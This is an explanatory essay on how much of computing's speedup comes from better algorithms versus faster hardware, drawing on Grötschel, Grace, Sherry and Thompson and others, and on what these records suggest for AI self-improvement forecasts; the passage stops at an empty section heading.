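# Uneven Algorithmic Progress Across Computational Problems and What It Implies for AI Capabilities

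## What speedup histories are and why AI researchers study them

A speedup history records how much faster computers have become at solving one kind of problem, and why. The speed comes partly from faster chips and partly from better algorithms, which reach the same answer in fewer steps. The split between the two varies enormously from problem to problem. For some problems, better algorithms have cut the work by factors that no chip could match. For many others, including many standard textbook problems, new algorithms have brought little or no speedup.

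People who think about the future of AI began studying these records because AI systems are software. Past improvements in software may help predict how AI will improve, especially if AI systems come to do the improving. But the records may be a poor guide, since sorting a list and holding a conversation are very different tasks.

### Algorithms and the size of a problem

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation* describes an algorithm as a procedure that takes a list of inputs, processes it and gives a correct solution. For example, a computer can sort names alphabetically by reading the whole list, moving the alphabetically first name to the front, and repeating this with the remaining names. With n names, it reads n names on the first pass, n − 1 on the next, and so on down to 1. The total is 0.5(n² + n) readings, or 500,500 for 1,000 names. Sherry and Thompson (2021) give the same formula in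 *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* for sorting the filenames in a directory.

Merge sort repeatedly cuts the list in half until every piece holds a single name, then joins the pieces back together in order. Joining takes few steps because each piece is already in order, so the computer only has to compare the names at the front. Each round of joining handles every name about once, and a list of 1,000 names needs about ten rounds, since ten halvings take 1,000 down to about 1. Merge sort therefore takes around 10,000 steps, a fiftieth as many as the simpler procedure.

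Both procedures solve the same precisely stated problem, so they belong to the same problem family, which many authors call an algorithm family. Sherry and Thompson traced 113 such families through textbooks and research papers and counted 18 algorithms in the comparison sorting family.

The number of names, n, is the input size. Asymptotic complexity describes how the number of steps grows as n grows. An algorithm is O(n²) if there is some constant C such that, for large enough n, it never needs more than Cn² steps. This notation ignores constant factors and lower-order terms, such as the 0.5 and the lone n in the formula above, so the first sorting procedure is O(n²). Merge sort is O(n log n). If the list doubles in length, the first procedure needs about four times as many steps and merge sort needs slightly more than twice as many.

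Merge sort is therefore fifty times faster only for lists of about 1,000 names. At a million names, it is about 25,000 times faster. A gain that grows with the size of the problem is called a scale-dependent gain, and any figure for it must include the reference point, which is the size at which it was measured. The notation also drops constants, so an algorithm can look better in the notation but be slower at every size anyone cares about. Sherry and Thompson mention a line of matrix multiplication methods, dating from 1990, whose constants are so large that they knew of no working implementation.

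### The advisers' claim of 2010

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of federally funded computing research. In a sidebar, the council wrote that progress in algorithms beats Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years. It said that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" the gains from faster processors.

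Their evidence came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. He examined how long a benchmark production-planning model would take to solve by linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, it would have taken 82 years. By 2003 it took about one minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

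One factor is the hardware gain, the speedup from running the same program on a newer machine. The other is the algorithmic gain, the speedup or better result from running a newer method on the same machine. The two multiply, so a 1,000-fold gain and a 43,000-fold gain combine into a 43-million-fold gain.

Totals like these are hard to compare with one another because they cover different spans of time, so researchers usually convert them to yearly rates. If speed improves by a factor F over t years, the average yearly improvement is F^(1/t) − 1, and the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln F. For Grötschel's algorithms, 43,000^(1/15) is about 2.04. Speed therefore rose by 104 percent a year, and the doubling time was 15 × 0.693 / 10.67, or just under a year. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

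| Source of the gain, 1988–2003 | Total factor | Average yearly improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,000 | 58% | 18 months |
| Algorithms | 43,000 | 104% | 12 months |
| Both together | 43 million | 223% | 7 months |

Converting to doublings makes the claim somewhat less dramatic. The total speedup from algorithms was 43 times the speedup from processors, but in doublings the comparison is about 15 to 10. Both descriptions are correct, so readers should check which one an author means by "vastly". An average also doesn't show when the gains occurred. The table would look the same if the whole algorithmic gain had arrived in a single year.

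The bigger problem is that this was one model. Grötschel also cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain in mixed-integer programming, but that adds little breadth because mixed-integer programming is a close relative of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers. *Designing a Digital Future* gives no figures for speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics, so the areas closest to AI were left unmeasured. The advisers thought algorithms in these areas had evolved remarkably, but said the improvement was hard to quantify because so much of it was in quality. Sherry and Thompson object that linear solvers are not guaranteed to be representative of algorithms in general. Their own survey supports this concern, since around half of the algorithm families in it had improved little or not at all.

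Grötschel's example also illustrates a distinction that matters for AI, between efficiency progress, which reduces the computing needed for a task computers can already do, and capability progress, which expands the set of tasks they can do at all. Going from 82 years to one minute is technically efficiency progress, since the 1988 program would eventually have solved the problem. But no factory waits 82 years for a production plan, so for the people who needed the plan, the task went from impossible to routine. Efficiency progress becomes capability progress when the computing is cheap enough that somebody will pay for it. However, a record of falling computing requirements on one fixed task does not show which new tasks will become possible, or when.

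### The question behind Grace's report

AI researchers came to this material because of a worry that predates the advisers' claim. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn this into a question about returns on investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked how much better an AI would become at cognitive work if it put that work into improving its algorithms or building faster computers.

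Yudkowsky described the possibilities using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. By analogy, if k were below 1 for AI, each round of self-improvement would produce a smaller gain than the last, and the process would die away. The argument for expecting this is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, and that the easy discoveries are made first. If k were slightly above 1, AI progress would look like the world economy, with steady compound growth at a faster pace. If k were far above 1, the result would be Good's intelligence explosion. The argument for this is that humans achieved all their compound growth without being able to enlarge or rewire their brains, whereas an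 AI could rewrite its own software.

The record of past improvements in algorithms bears on k, because better algorithms are one thing an AI could invest in. Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, set out to collect that record. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, says the work was meant to shed light on this problem, and defines algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware.

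Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, asked how fast algorithms improve and whether progress is smooth (many small steps) or lumpy (a few large ones). She also asked whether it speeds up or runs into diminishing returns, and how much of it comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. The answers affect what to expect from an intelligence explosion. If algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, one might take about that long. If single insights bring big jumps, the transition could be abrupt, and a small group with one lucky idea could pull far ahead. If an insight yields its gains gradually over many years, luck matters less and competitors have time to catch up. If progress has been predictable, an explosion is less likely to surprise people.

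Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and cautioned that past rates of progress are not strong indicators of what happens after human-level AI, because AI researchers might be more productive than human ones and would probably attract far more money. Knowing how much progress a given amount of research effort produces would be more useful, but effort is hard to measure, and most of the data she collected cover only results.

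Yudkowsky was even warier of historical parallels. He wanted people to work out the underlying mechanism of returns on cognitive investment, and to use history to rule out mechanisms that do not fit. This is a more modest use of Grace's data than extending a trend line, and probably a better one.

### What Grace found

The six domains were satisfiability solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true), the board games chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as mixed-integer programming, and machine learning. Grace concluded that in many of them, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

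Since speedups multiply, this can be read in doublings. While processors became 1,000 times faster, which is ten doublings, algorithms would have added another five to ten, a further factor of 32 to 1,000. That is a lot of progress, but far short of Grötschel's 43,000, an example Grace thought had very likely been picked to show a large speedup. The translation into doublings is loose, however, because progress in several of her domains is not measured as speed. Chess progress is measured in rating points, and factoring progress in digits.

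Her other main finding was that improvements tend to be incremental and form a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years, although gains in individual years varied substantially and were rarely zero. After two years, solving an individual satisfiability problem sometimes took almost as long as before and sometimes took a tiny fraction of the time. The evidence on physics simulations was too ambiguous to support a conclusion, and the data provided little information about the long-run path of any particular problem. Sherry and Thompson, who counted only improvements in asymptotic complexity, later described smooth progress in hardware but large, infrequent jumps in algorithms. The two results need not conflict, because Grace mostly tracked the performance of whole programs, which programmers tune all the time. A problem family's programs can keep getting faster even if it goes decades without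 a better exponent.

The report's machine learning findings are out of date. Grace found steeply diminishing progress, in percentage accuracy, across various forms of machine learning, with some faster gains in computer vision. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence relevant to AI forecasting, noted in its summary of her findings that nobody had updated them since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had generally sped up by 2017.

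Forecasters used the histories anyway. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. It then treated future algorithmic progress as additional computing, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. The combined quantity, called effective compute, is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Cotra's median date for human-level AI was 2050, but the date in a forecast of this kind depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

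Grace was writing about a time when AI would do the research, and AI systems now do some of the work of finding faster methods and the limits on them. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, partly machine-checked proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). By that result, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the method taught in school, and no future algorithm can have a lower exponent.

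How much AI speeds up AI research is less clear. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites self-reported productivity gains of around twofold in one study and around fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and notes that both sources urge a great deal of caution. METR also thinks it plausible that AI agents can do well on textbook optimisation problems without being able to improve the highly tuned algorithms that leading laboratories use. Even if researchers work four times as fast, their algorithms may not improve four times as fast, because that depends on how much improvement each unit of effort produces, which Grace could not measure.

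Two questions remain. One is whether algorithmic progress is smooth or lumpy, and how much the answer depends on the domain and on what is measured. The other is whether the answer is informative about AI systems, whose abilities are strikingly uneven from task to task, or whether programs that sort lists and factor numbers are too different from them.

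## How hardware gains are separated from algorithmic gains

Computers and programs improve together, so the historical record shows only the total speedup. To separate the hardware and software gains, researchers need to know something nobody observed at the time, such as how fast a 2001 computer would have run a 2020 program. They can estimate this in five ways: run old and new programs on one machine, run old and new programs on both old and new machines, count the algorithms' steps on paper, subtract an estimated hardware effect from the total, or fit a statistical model to many systems. These methods can disagree even if every measurement is correct, because part of the gain may depend on having both the new machine and the new program.

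### Replaying old and new programs on one machine

The most direct method is to run old and new programs on the same computer and take the ratio of their running times. This requires working copies of both programs and a set of test problems. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) did this for linear and mixed-integer programming. On a modern computer, the best solvers of 2020 were about 9 times faster than the best of around 2001 on linear problems, and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones.

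Those figures cover only the problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. In a standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 62 percent. A speedup can't be calculated without an old running time, so analysts often substitute the time limit, and the result then depends heavily on the limit they choose. The speedup on this set was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Scoring each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit raised it to 8,125-fold. Koch and colleagues thought it sounder to report both the 50-fold speedup and the old solvers' 62 percent failure rate.

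For neural networks, researchers can fix a level of performance and compare the computation needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks. They counted arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so chip speed did not affect the result. By 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations. However, AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain from the same newer networks would have been 30-fold.

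Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out the gain from doing something for the first time, because the comparison requires an older system that could already do it. Hernandez and Brown think their figure may greatly understate progress because of this omission.

### Crossing programs with machines

A full comparison needs four measurements of performance, P:

| | Old machine | New machine |
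|---|---|---|
| Old program | P₀₀ | P₀₁ |
| New program | P₁₀ | P₁₁ |

Speedups multiply, so it is easier to work in logarithms, which add:

- H = log P₀₁ − log P₀₀ is the hardware gain with the old program.
- A = log P₁₀ − log P₀₀ is the algorithmic gain on the old machine.
- I = log P₁₁ − log P₁₀ − log P₀₁ + log P₀₀ is the interaction term.

The total gain, log P₁₁ − log P₀₀, equals H + A + I. If the new machine speeds up both programs by the same factor, I is zero and the split between hardware and algorithms doesn't depend on which upgrade comes first. Otherwise it does. If the user buys the new machine before installing the new program, hardware accounts for H and algorithms for A + I. If the program comes first, algorithms account for A and hardware for H + I. Both splits are valid. Grötschel's two factors account for his whole total, so any interaction is already included in one of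 them.

Koch and colleagues implicitly counted the hardware gain first. They ran the same old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern computer and found a hardware gain of about 20, though it ranged from about 15 to more than 45 depending on the problem. They multiplied this 20 by the algorithmic gain of 50 to get a total of 1,000 for mixed-integer programming. Because they measured the hardware gain with the old solver, the 50 includes the interaction between new hardware and new algorithms. That interaction is probably positive, since the new solvers could use eight processor cores and far more memory than a typical computer had in 2001. Nobody can calculate its size from this experiment, because the new solvers would not run on the old 32-bit computers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) mistakenly describes the study as having run new solvers on old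 hardware.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) filled all four cells for satisfiability solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They still warned that the two kinds of progress cannot be separated entirely, because programmers write for the chips they have and chip designers respond to what programs need. The economist Robin Hanson also suggested, in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and that faster hardware lets researchers explore more of them. If he is right, even A is partly due to hardware.

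One way to divide the credit is to use Shapley values, which Erdil and Besiroglu borrowed from game theory. This method averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of upgrades. With two factors, each gets half of the interaction term I. The rule is fair, but it is a convention, and it doesn't show what would have happened if only one factor had improved.

### Counting steps on paper

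Sherry and Thompson avoided machines altogether. Their inputs were published algorithms and a chosen problem size n, and their output was the number of steps the old algorithm takes divided by the number the new one takes. The choice of n can matter more than anything else. Suppose that method A takes n² steps and method B takes 100·n·log₂n:

| Problem size n | Steps for A | Steps for B | Gain from B |
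|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 66,000 | 0.15 (B is slower) |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 997,000 | 1.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 2 billion | 502 |

The gain depends on the reference point, as it did with the two sorting procedures, but here it almost vanishes at 1,000 items and becomes a loss at 100. Real cases can be just as extreme. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculated a 15-fold improvement at n = 100 and about a 4 million-fold improvement at n = 100 million.

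The same example can produce an interaction term. Suppose the user has a fixed amount of time, in which the old machine can take a million steps and the new one a trillion. The largest problems that fit are:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Method B | 1,003 | about 350 million |

The new machine alone multiplies the feasible size by 1,000, and the new method, B, alone does almost nothing. Together they multiply it by about 350,000. In base-10 logarithms, the hardware term H is 3, the algorithm term A is about 0 and the interaction term I is about 2.5. Either the inventor of B or the chip maker could claim credit for the extra factor of 350, because B provides it only on the new machine.

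Counting steps also has weaknesses. Sherry and Thompson used the worst case for each algorithm, which avoids assumptions about typical inputs but may not match what users experience. They also left out constants. In the example above, dropping the 100 would make B's negligible gain at n = 1,000 appear to be 100-fold. To check how often this happens, they reconstructed the step counts with constants for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of their families, and the gains barely changed. Inflated constants therefore seem rare, although they may be more common among the algorithms that were too complicated to count.

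The bigger omission is practical engineering. The method doesn't count gains from using less memory, spreading work across processors, or anything else that leaves the worst case unchanged. For example, a step count could easily have missed the entire ninefold speedup in linear programming solvers during a period when, according to Koch and colleagues, theory made little progress.

### Subtracting the hardware effect

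Often the only evidence is a record of results achieved on whatever computers people had, with no old programs to run or step counts to compare. In such cases, Grace estimated the algorithmic gain by subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from total progress. This requires the record, the rate at which hardware improved, and an estimate of how much results improve when hardware doubles in speed.

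The algorithmic gain is what remains after subtracting the hardware gain from the total, so any error in those two numbers carries over to it. Grace reports that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. She cites David Levy and Monty Newborn's estimates that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one level deeper and that each level adds about 200 points. That works out to 77 points per doubling of speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, hardware adds about 52 points a year, which would leave nothing for algorithms. Grace found this implausible. Another comparison she cites suggests that doubling the number of machines adds 30 to 60 points. At 30 points per doubling, hardware adds 20 points a year and algorithms add the other 30, making them the larger factor.

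There may be no single rate for converting hardware speed into playing strength. The studies that Levy and Newborn describe found that an extra level of search helped less once programs were already strong, so the gain from faster hardware also depends on the program's starting strength.

### Fitting a statistical model

The fifth method uses many systems that differ in several ways at once. Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 image classifiers and recorded each one's accuracy, publication date, training compute and number of training images. They then fitted a model in which accuracy depends on an effective data budget and on a (logarithmic) effective compute budget:

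C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

Here b measures how much a year of progress helps and c measures how much extra compute helps. Algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every ln 2 × c/b years. The estimated doubling time was about nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to 231 language models and tested about 90 versions of the equation.

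The method can use systems that are too expensive to retrain, but it relies heavily on the form of the equation. Adding the year to the logarithm of compute, with no interaction term, assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. There is some evidence against this assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

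A commenter on the LessWrong post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* proposed a test for whether compute and algorithms interact. The test compares a 2022 system trained with compute X, a 2021 system trained with k times as much, and a 2020 system trained with k² times as much. If the 2021 system beats both of the others for some k, then compute and algorithms are probably complements, each making the other more valuable. Someone replied that the question was interesting but difficult to answer.

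The effect attributed to the year also covers everything else that changed over time, including better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is responsible for much of the measured progress in language models. Such models can also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given moment. An earlier paper by the Epoch AI article's author made that assumption, and the article accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

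The estimated rate of progress also depends on the chosen level of performance. From their fitted model, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every 0.7 months. Early designs could reach 60 percent with modest extra compute, but would have needed enormous amounts to reach 88 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu used this difference to criticise threshold-based estimates such as Hernandez and Brown's, which took AlexNet's relatively low accuracy as the target.

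### Biases in what gets measured

Even a perfect separation of hardware gains from algorithmic gains would cover only the problems people chose to measure, and most of the biases in that choice make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Problems often become well known because their algorithms improved, so a list of well-known examples will overstate typical progress. Authors may also have a reason to look for large gains. Grace took her physics simulation data from a report apparently written to encourage support for such simulations. Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed and analysed the benchmark behind one of the best-known records of solver progress.

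Benchmarks and competitions also tend to overstate progress, because developers tune their programs to the test problems. Koch and colleagues concede that this may have inflated their own results. Another reason is that speed and accuracy are easier to measure than usefulness. Voice recognition, for example, may improve quickly on a standard test while the range of situations in which it works well grows more slowly.

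Replays also overstate the gain because programmers tuned old programs for machines with little memory. On a modern computer those programs leave most of the memory unused, so the new program's advantage is larger than it would have been on the old machine. Other biases understate the gain. A benchmark that records an unfinished run as if it had ended at the time limit makes the old solver look faster than it was. The version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained had better starting values than the original, which also made the old system look better than it was.

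Grace advises trusting competitions more than retrospective comparisons, and problems singled out early more than those picked after some progress was visible. Competition organisers choose problems before they know the results, so they cannot select the ones that improved most. In her satisfiability data, retrospective surveys showed significantly faster progress than competitions did. Competitions still steer effort, but this does not seem to have mattered much in that case, since progress was faster on random problems, which the organisers replaced every year, than on industrial and handcrafted problems, some of which they reused. She also considers the optimistic samples useful for estimating how fast progress can be at the high end.

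## Step-count improvements in exact and approximate algorithms

Sherry and Thompson reduced the bias toward famous successes by letting textbook authors choose the problems. They chose 11 subfields, from cryptography to bioinformatics, by comparing courses at 20 leading universities. For each subfield, they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They kept every problem that a textbook author considered important and that at least one research paper had addressed, then traced the algorithms for these problems through 1,137 papers. The older textbooks help reduce the bias because their authors couldn't know which problems would later see large speedups.

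### A survey of 113 problem families

The 113 families contain about eight algorithms each, but most of those algorithms did not lower the worst-case step count. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. The survey covers only problems with an exact answer and methods guaranteed to find it, which excludes tasks such as detecting edges in a photograph.

To get a yearly rate, Sherry and Thompson divided the old algorithm's steps by the new one's at a chosen input size n. They then averaged this factor F over t years with the same formula as for Grötschel's gains, F^(1/t) − 1. They excluded years before 1940, since otherwise any algorithm known to the ancient Greeks would have an average rate near zero. They also counted a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement. At n = 1 billion, going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n gives a speedup factor about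 300 million digits long, but no computer could run either version.

One of the families is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers reduced this to n², then n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, the total gain is a trillionfold. That averages 93 percent a year over the 42 years to 2019, although all of it came in the first five.

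Sherry and Thompson could calculate rates for 110 of the families, and compared them with a standard benchmark of processor speed:

| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Doubling time at the median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

Improvement in the median algorithm family overtakes hardware improvement only when inputs reach about 1.06 trillion items. The advisers' 2010 claim that algorithms had beaten processors in many areas therefore holds for a large minority of problems when inputs are large, but fails for most problems at all three sizes in the table.

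Improvement also varied widely around these medians. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even at a billion items. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year because they went from exponential to polynomial time, where the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n. Any such change easily exceeds 1,000 percent a year. At n = 1,000, going from 2^n steps to n³ saves a factor of about 10^292, or roughly 700,000-fold every year over 50 years. The 14 percent is therefore best read as the share of families that went from infeasible to feasible.

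### Optimal binary search trees

A binary search tree stores words so that a program can find one by comparing it with the word at the top, going left or right, and repeating. If users look up some words far more often than others, placing those words near the top saves time. The problem is to find the tree with the lowest average number of comparisons, given how often users look up each word.

The naive method tries every tree. There are 16,796 trees for 10 words, 6.6 billion for 20, and about 10^57 for 100. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by solving small pieces first and storing the answers. The best tree for any run of neighbouring words consists of a top word plus the best tree on each side of it, and the program has already found those smaller trees. A list of 100 words contains 5,050 runs, and trying every top word for each takes 171,700 trials. For n words, the number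 of trials grows as n³.

Sherry and Thompson credit Donald Knuth with reaching cubic time in 1971. They credit T. C. Hu and A. C. Tucker with a method from the same year that takes about n log n steps, or roughly 700 for 100 words. The first advance cut the work by a factor of about 10^51 and the second by a factor of about 250. Nobody has since found an exact method with a better growth rate. The survey leaves out linear-time methods because they are approximate.

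These figures ignore constant factors, which Sherry and Thompson found made little difference in the families they could check. Only 11 percent of the papers reported a full step count, so Sherry and Thompson usually reconstructed one from the published outline of the program. Counting sort, for example, has four loops that each run through a list of n items, so it takes 4n steps. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants even fell by 28 percent on average. Fast matrix multiplication is an important exception because its constants are huge.

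### Why so many families stand still

For many problems, algorithms cannot improve further because of a proven lower bound, a minimum number of steps that every possible algorithm must take. Sorting is the standard example. A list of 1,000 names can start in 1,000! different orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and a sorting program has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort takes around 10,000 steps, so there is almost no room for improvement.

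Emily Liu and colleagues collected such proofs for Sherry and Thompson's families to find how many of the best algorithms match their lower bound. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 percent do, but *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) says the same research found around half.

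However, the optimal half and the stagnant half are different groups. The maximum subarray problem improved a trillionfold before reaching an optimal algorithm, which cannot be beaten because any method must read all n numbers. Other families have not improved because they remain intractable. About 31 percent began with exponential or worse algorithms. If the fastest-improving 14 percent all came from that group, about 17 percent of families still take exponential time, and the survey's rules count them as unimproved. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that some problems received little attention.

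Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, a higher share than in any later decade. The slowdown could be because many problems had reached their limits, or because researchers had found the easy improvements first or moved on to approximate methods.

Some lower bounds are less secure than the one for sorting because they depend on an unproved hypothesis. A common one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses has three options. Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that every method takes exponentially many steps. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, formalised in the proof checker Lean, in which the exponent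 grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced a similar result the day before.

These algorithms have no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store. But theorists must now find new support for every lower bound that relied on ETH. If Liu's survey includes any problems with such bounds, their best algorithms are no longer known to be optimal.

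### Memory and parallel processing

An algorithm can also improve by using less memory. This matters because processors have sped up faster than memory access, so many programs spend much of their time waiting for data. Rome and colleagues worked out the memory requirements of more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems, the original 113 plus five that they separated out. They counted only working memory, excluding the input and the output.

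Nearly 80 percent of the problems had seen no improvement in how memory use grows with n. Many had little room to improve, since for 84 percent of the problems the best method needs working memory that grows no faster than the input. Researchers may also have neglected memory use, because only 14 percent of the papers that introduced an algorithm analysed it.

Where memory use did improve, the gains were often large compared with those in hardware. Rome and colleagues estimate that the access speed of standard memory chips has risen by only 3 percent a year since 2000, and memory use improved faster than that for about 20 percent of the problems. They also found that for 17 percent of problems, the fastest algorithm is now not the one that needs the least memory. Progress on those problems has no single measure, because it depends on whether time or memory is scarce.

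Parallel algorithms spread the steps across many processors without reducing the total number of steps. According to Li and colleagues, a survey by Daniel Tontici found at least one parallel algorithm for over half of the problems. Typical speedups were 10- to 100-fold on personal computers and about a millionfold on supercomputers. These gains are an extreme case of the interaction between hardware and algorithms, since they require both multiple processors and a program that can divide its work among them.

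### Trading accuracy for speed

Users often don't need the exact answer. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver has to visit every stop and return home by the shortest route. All known exact methods take exponential time, and solving one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method whose step count grows with the cube of the number of stops guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one.

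Li and colleagues collected 332 approximate algorithms to find out how often approximation helps. They compared the best approximate method with the best exact one for each of the 118 problems that Rome and colleagues studied. Approximation improved the growth rate for about 20 percent of the problems. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems became solvable in polynomial time. The share of problems solvable in linear time, which matters most for very large datasets, rose from 35 to 43 percent.

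They then calculated yearly improvement rates at three input sizes and four levels of permitted error. In every combination, around 85 to 90 percent of problems had no noticeable speedup. Most of the rest had enormous speedups, and very few had moderate ones.

Approximation can help in two very different ways. The first is to lower the exponent of a problem that was already feasible. The usual exact methods take about V³ steps to find the shortest path between every pair of V points in a simple network. A 1999 algorithm takes about V^2.5 × √(log V) steps and gives answers that are at most two links too long. Ignoring constants, that makes it 10 times faster for 1,000 points and about 220 times faster for a million. The second is to take a problem from exponential to polynomial time, as approximation did for the travelling salesman, which is a larger gain than any hardware could provide.

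Allowing larger errors made little difference. When Li and colleagues relaxed the limit from a constant error bound to any reasonable error, only one problem, set cover, moved to a faster class. Set cover asks for the smallest selection from a collection of sets that still includes every item. For three quarters of the problems that have approximate algorithms, users can make the error as small as they like by accepting a longer running time.

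The 20 percent figure probably understates how useful approximation is in practice. Sixty of the problems had no approximate algorithms, often because they ask a yes-or-no question, whose answer can't be slightly wrong. For another 30, every algorithm either solved an irrelevant variant or had a speed or error that nobody had analysed. The survey therefore excludes methods that work well in practice but have no proven guarantee. Li and colleagues still see a reason to be sceptical of neural networks, which approximate by nature.

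### The Unique Games Conjecture and the limits of approximation

For some problems, getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it. Theorists show this by proving that the approximation is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem. Most theorists think no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

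The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, concerns a puzzle in which a program must colour many points. Each rule links two points, and for any colour of one point it allows exactly one colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because the colour of one point determines the colour of every point connected to it. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes hard once a small share of the rules must fail. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell puzzles in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from those in which at most 1 percent can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it more loosely as a constraint problem that is extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

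On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a version for Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the consequences for approximation. Semidefinite programming, one of the main tools in the field, replaces the either-or choices in a problem with vectors, solves the resulting easier problem in polynomial time, and converts the vectors back into choices. The conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than this method gives is NP-hard.

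Max Cut, one of these problems, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random division cuts half of the links on average, and semidefinite programming guarantees a better result. The October release also included direct proofs of the best possible hardness results for Max Cut and for constraint problems in general, so these limits do not depend on the Unique Games proof alone.

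For these problems, no polynomial-time method can improve on the best known accuracy guarantee unless P = NP. This limit applies only to worst-case accuracy, so someone could still find a faster way to reach the same accuracy, or a method that does better on the inputs people actually have. NP-hardness also no longer suggests that a problem needs exponential time, since the hypothesis that connected the two is false.

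### The matrix multiplication exponent

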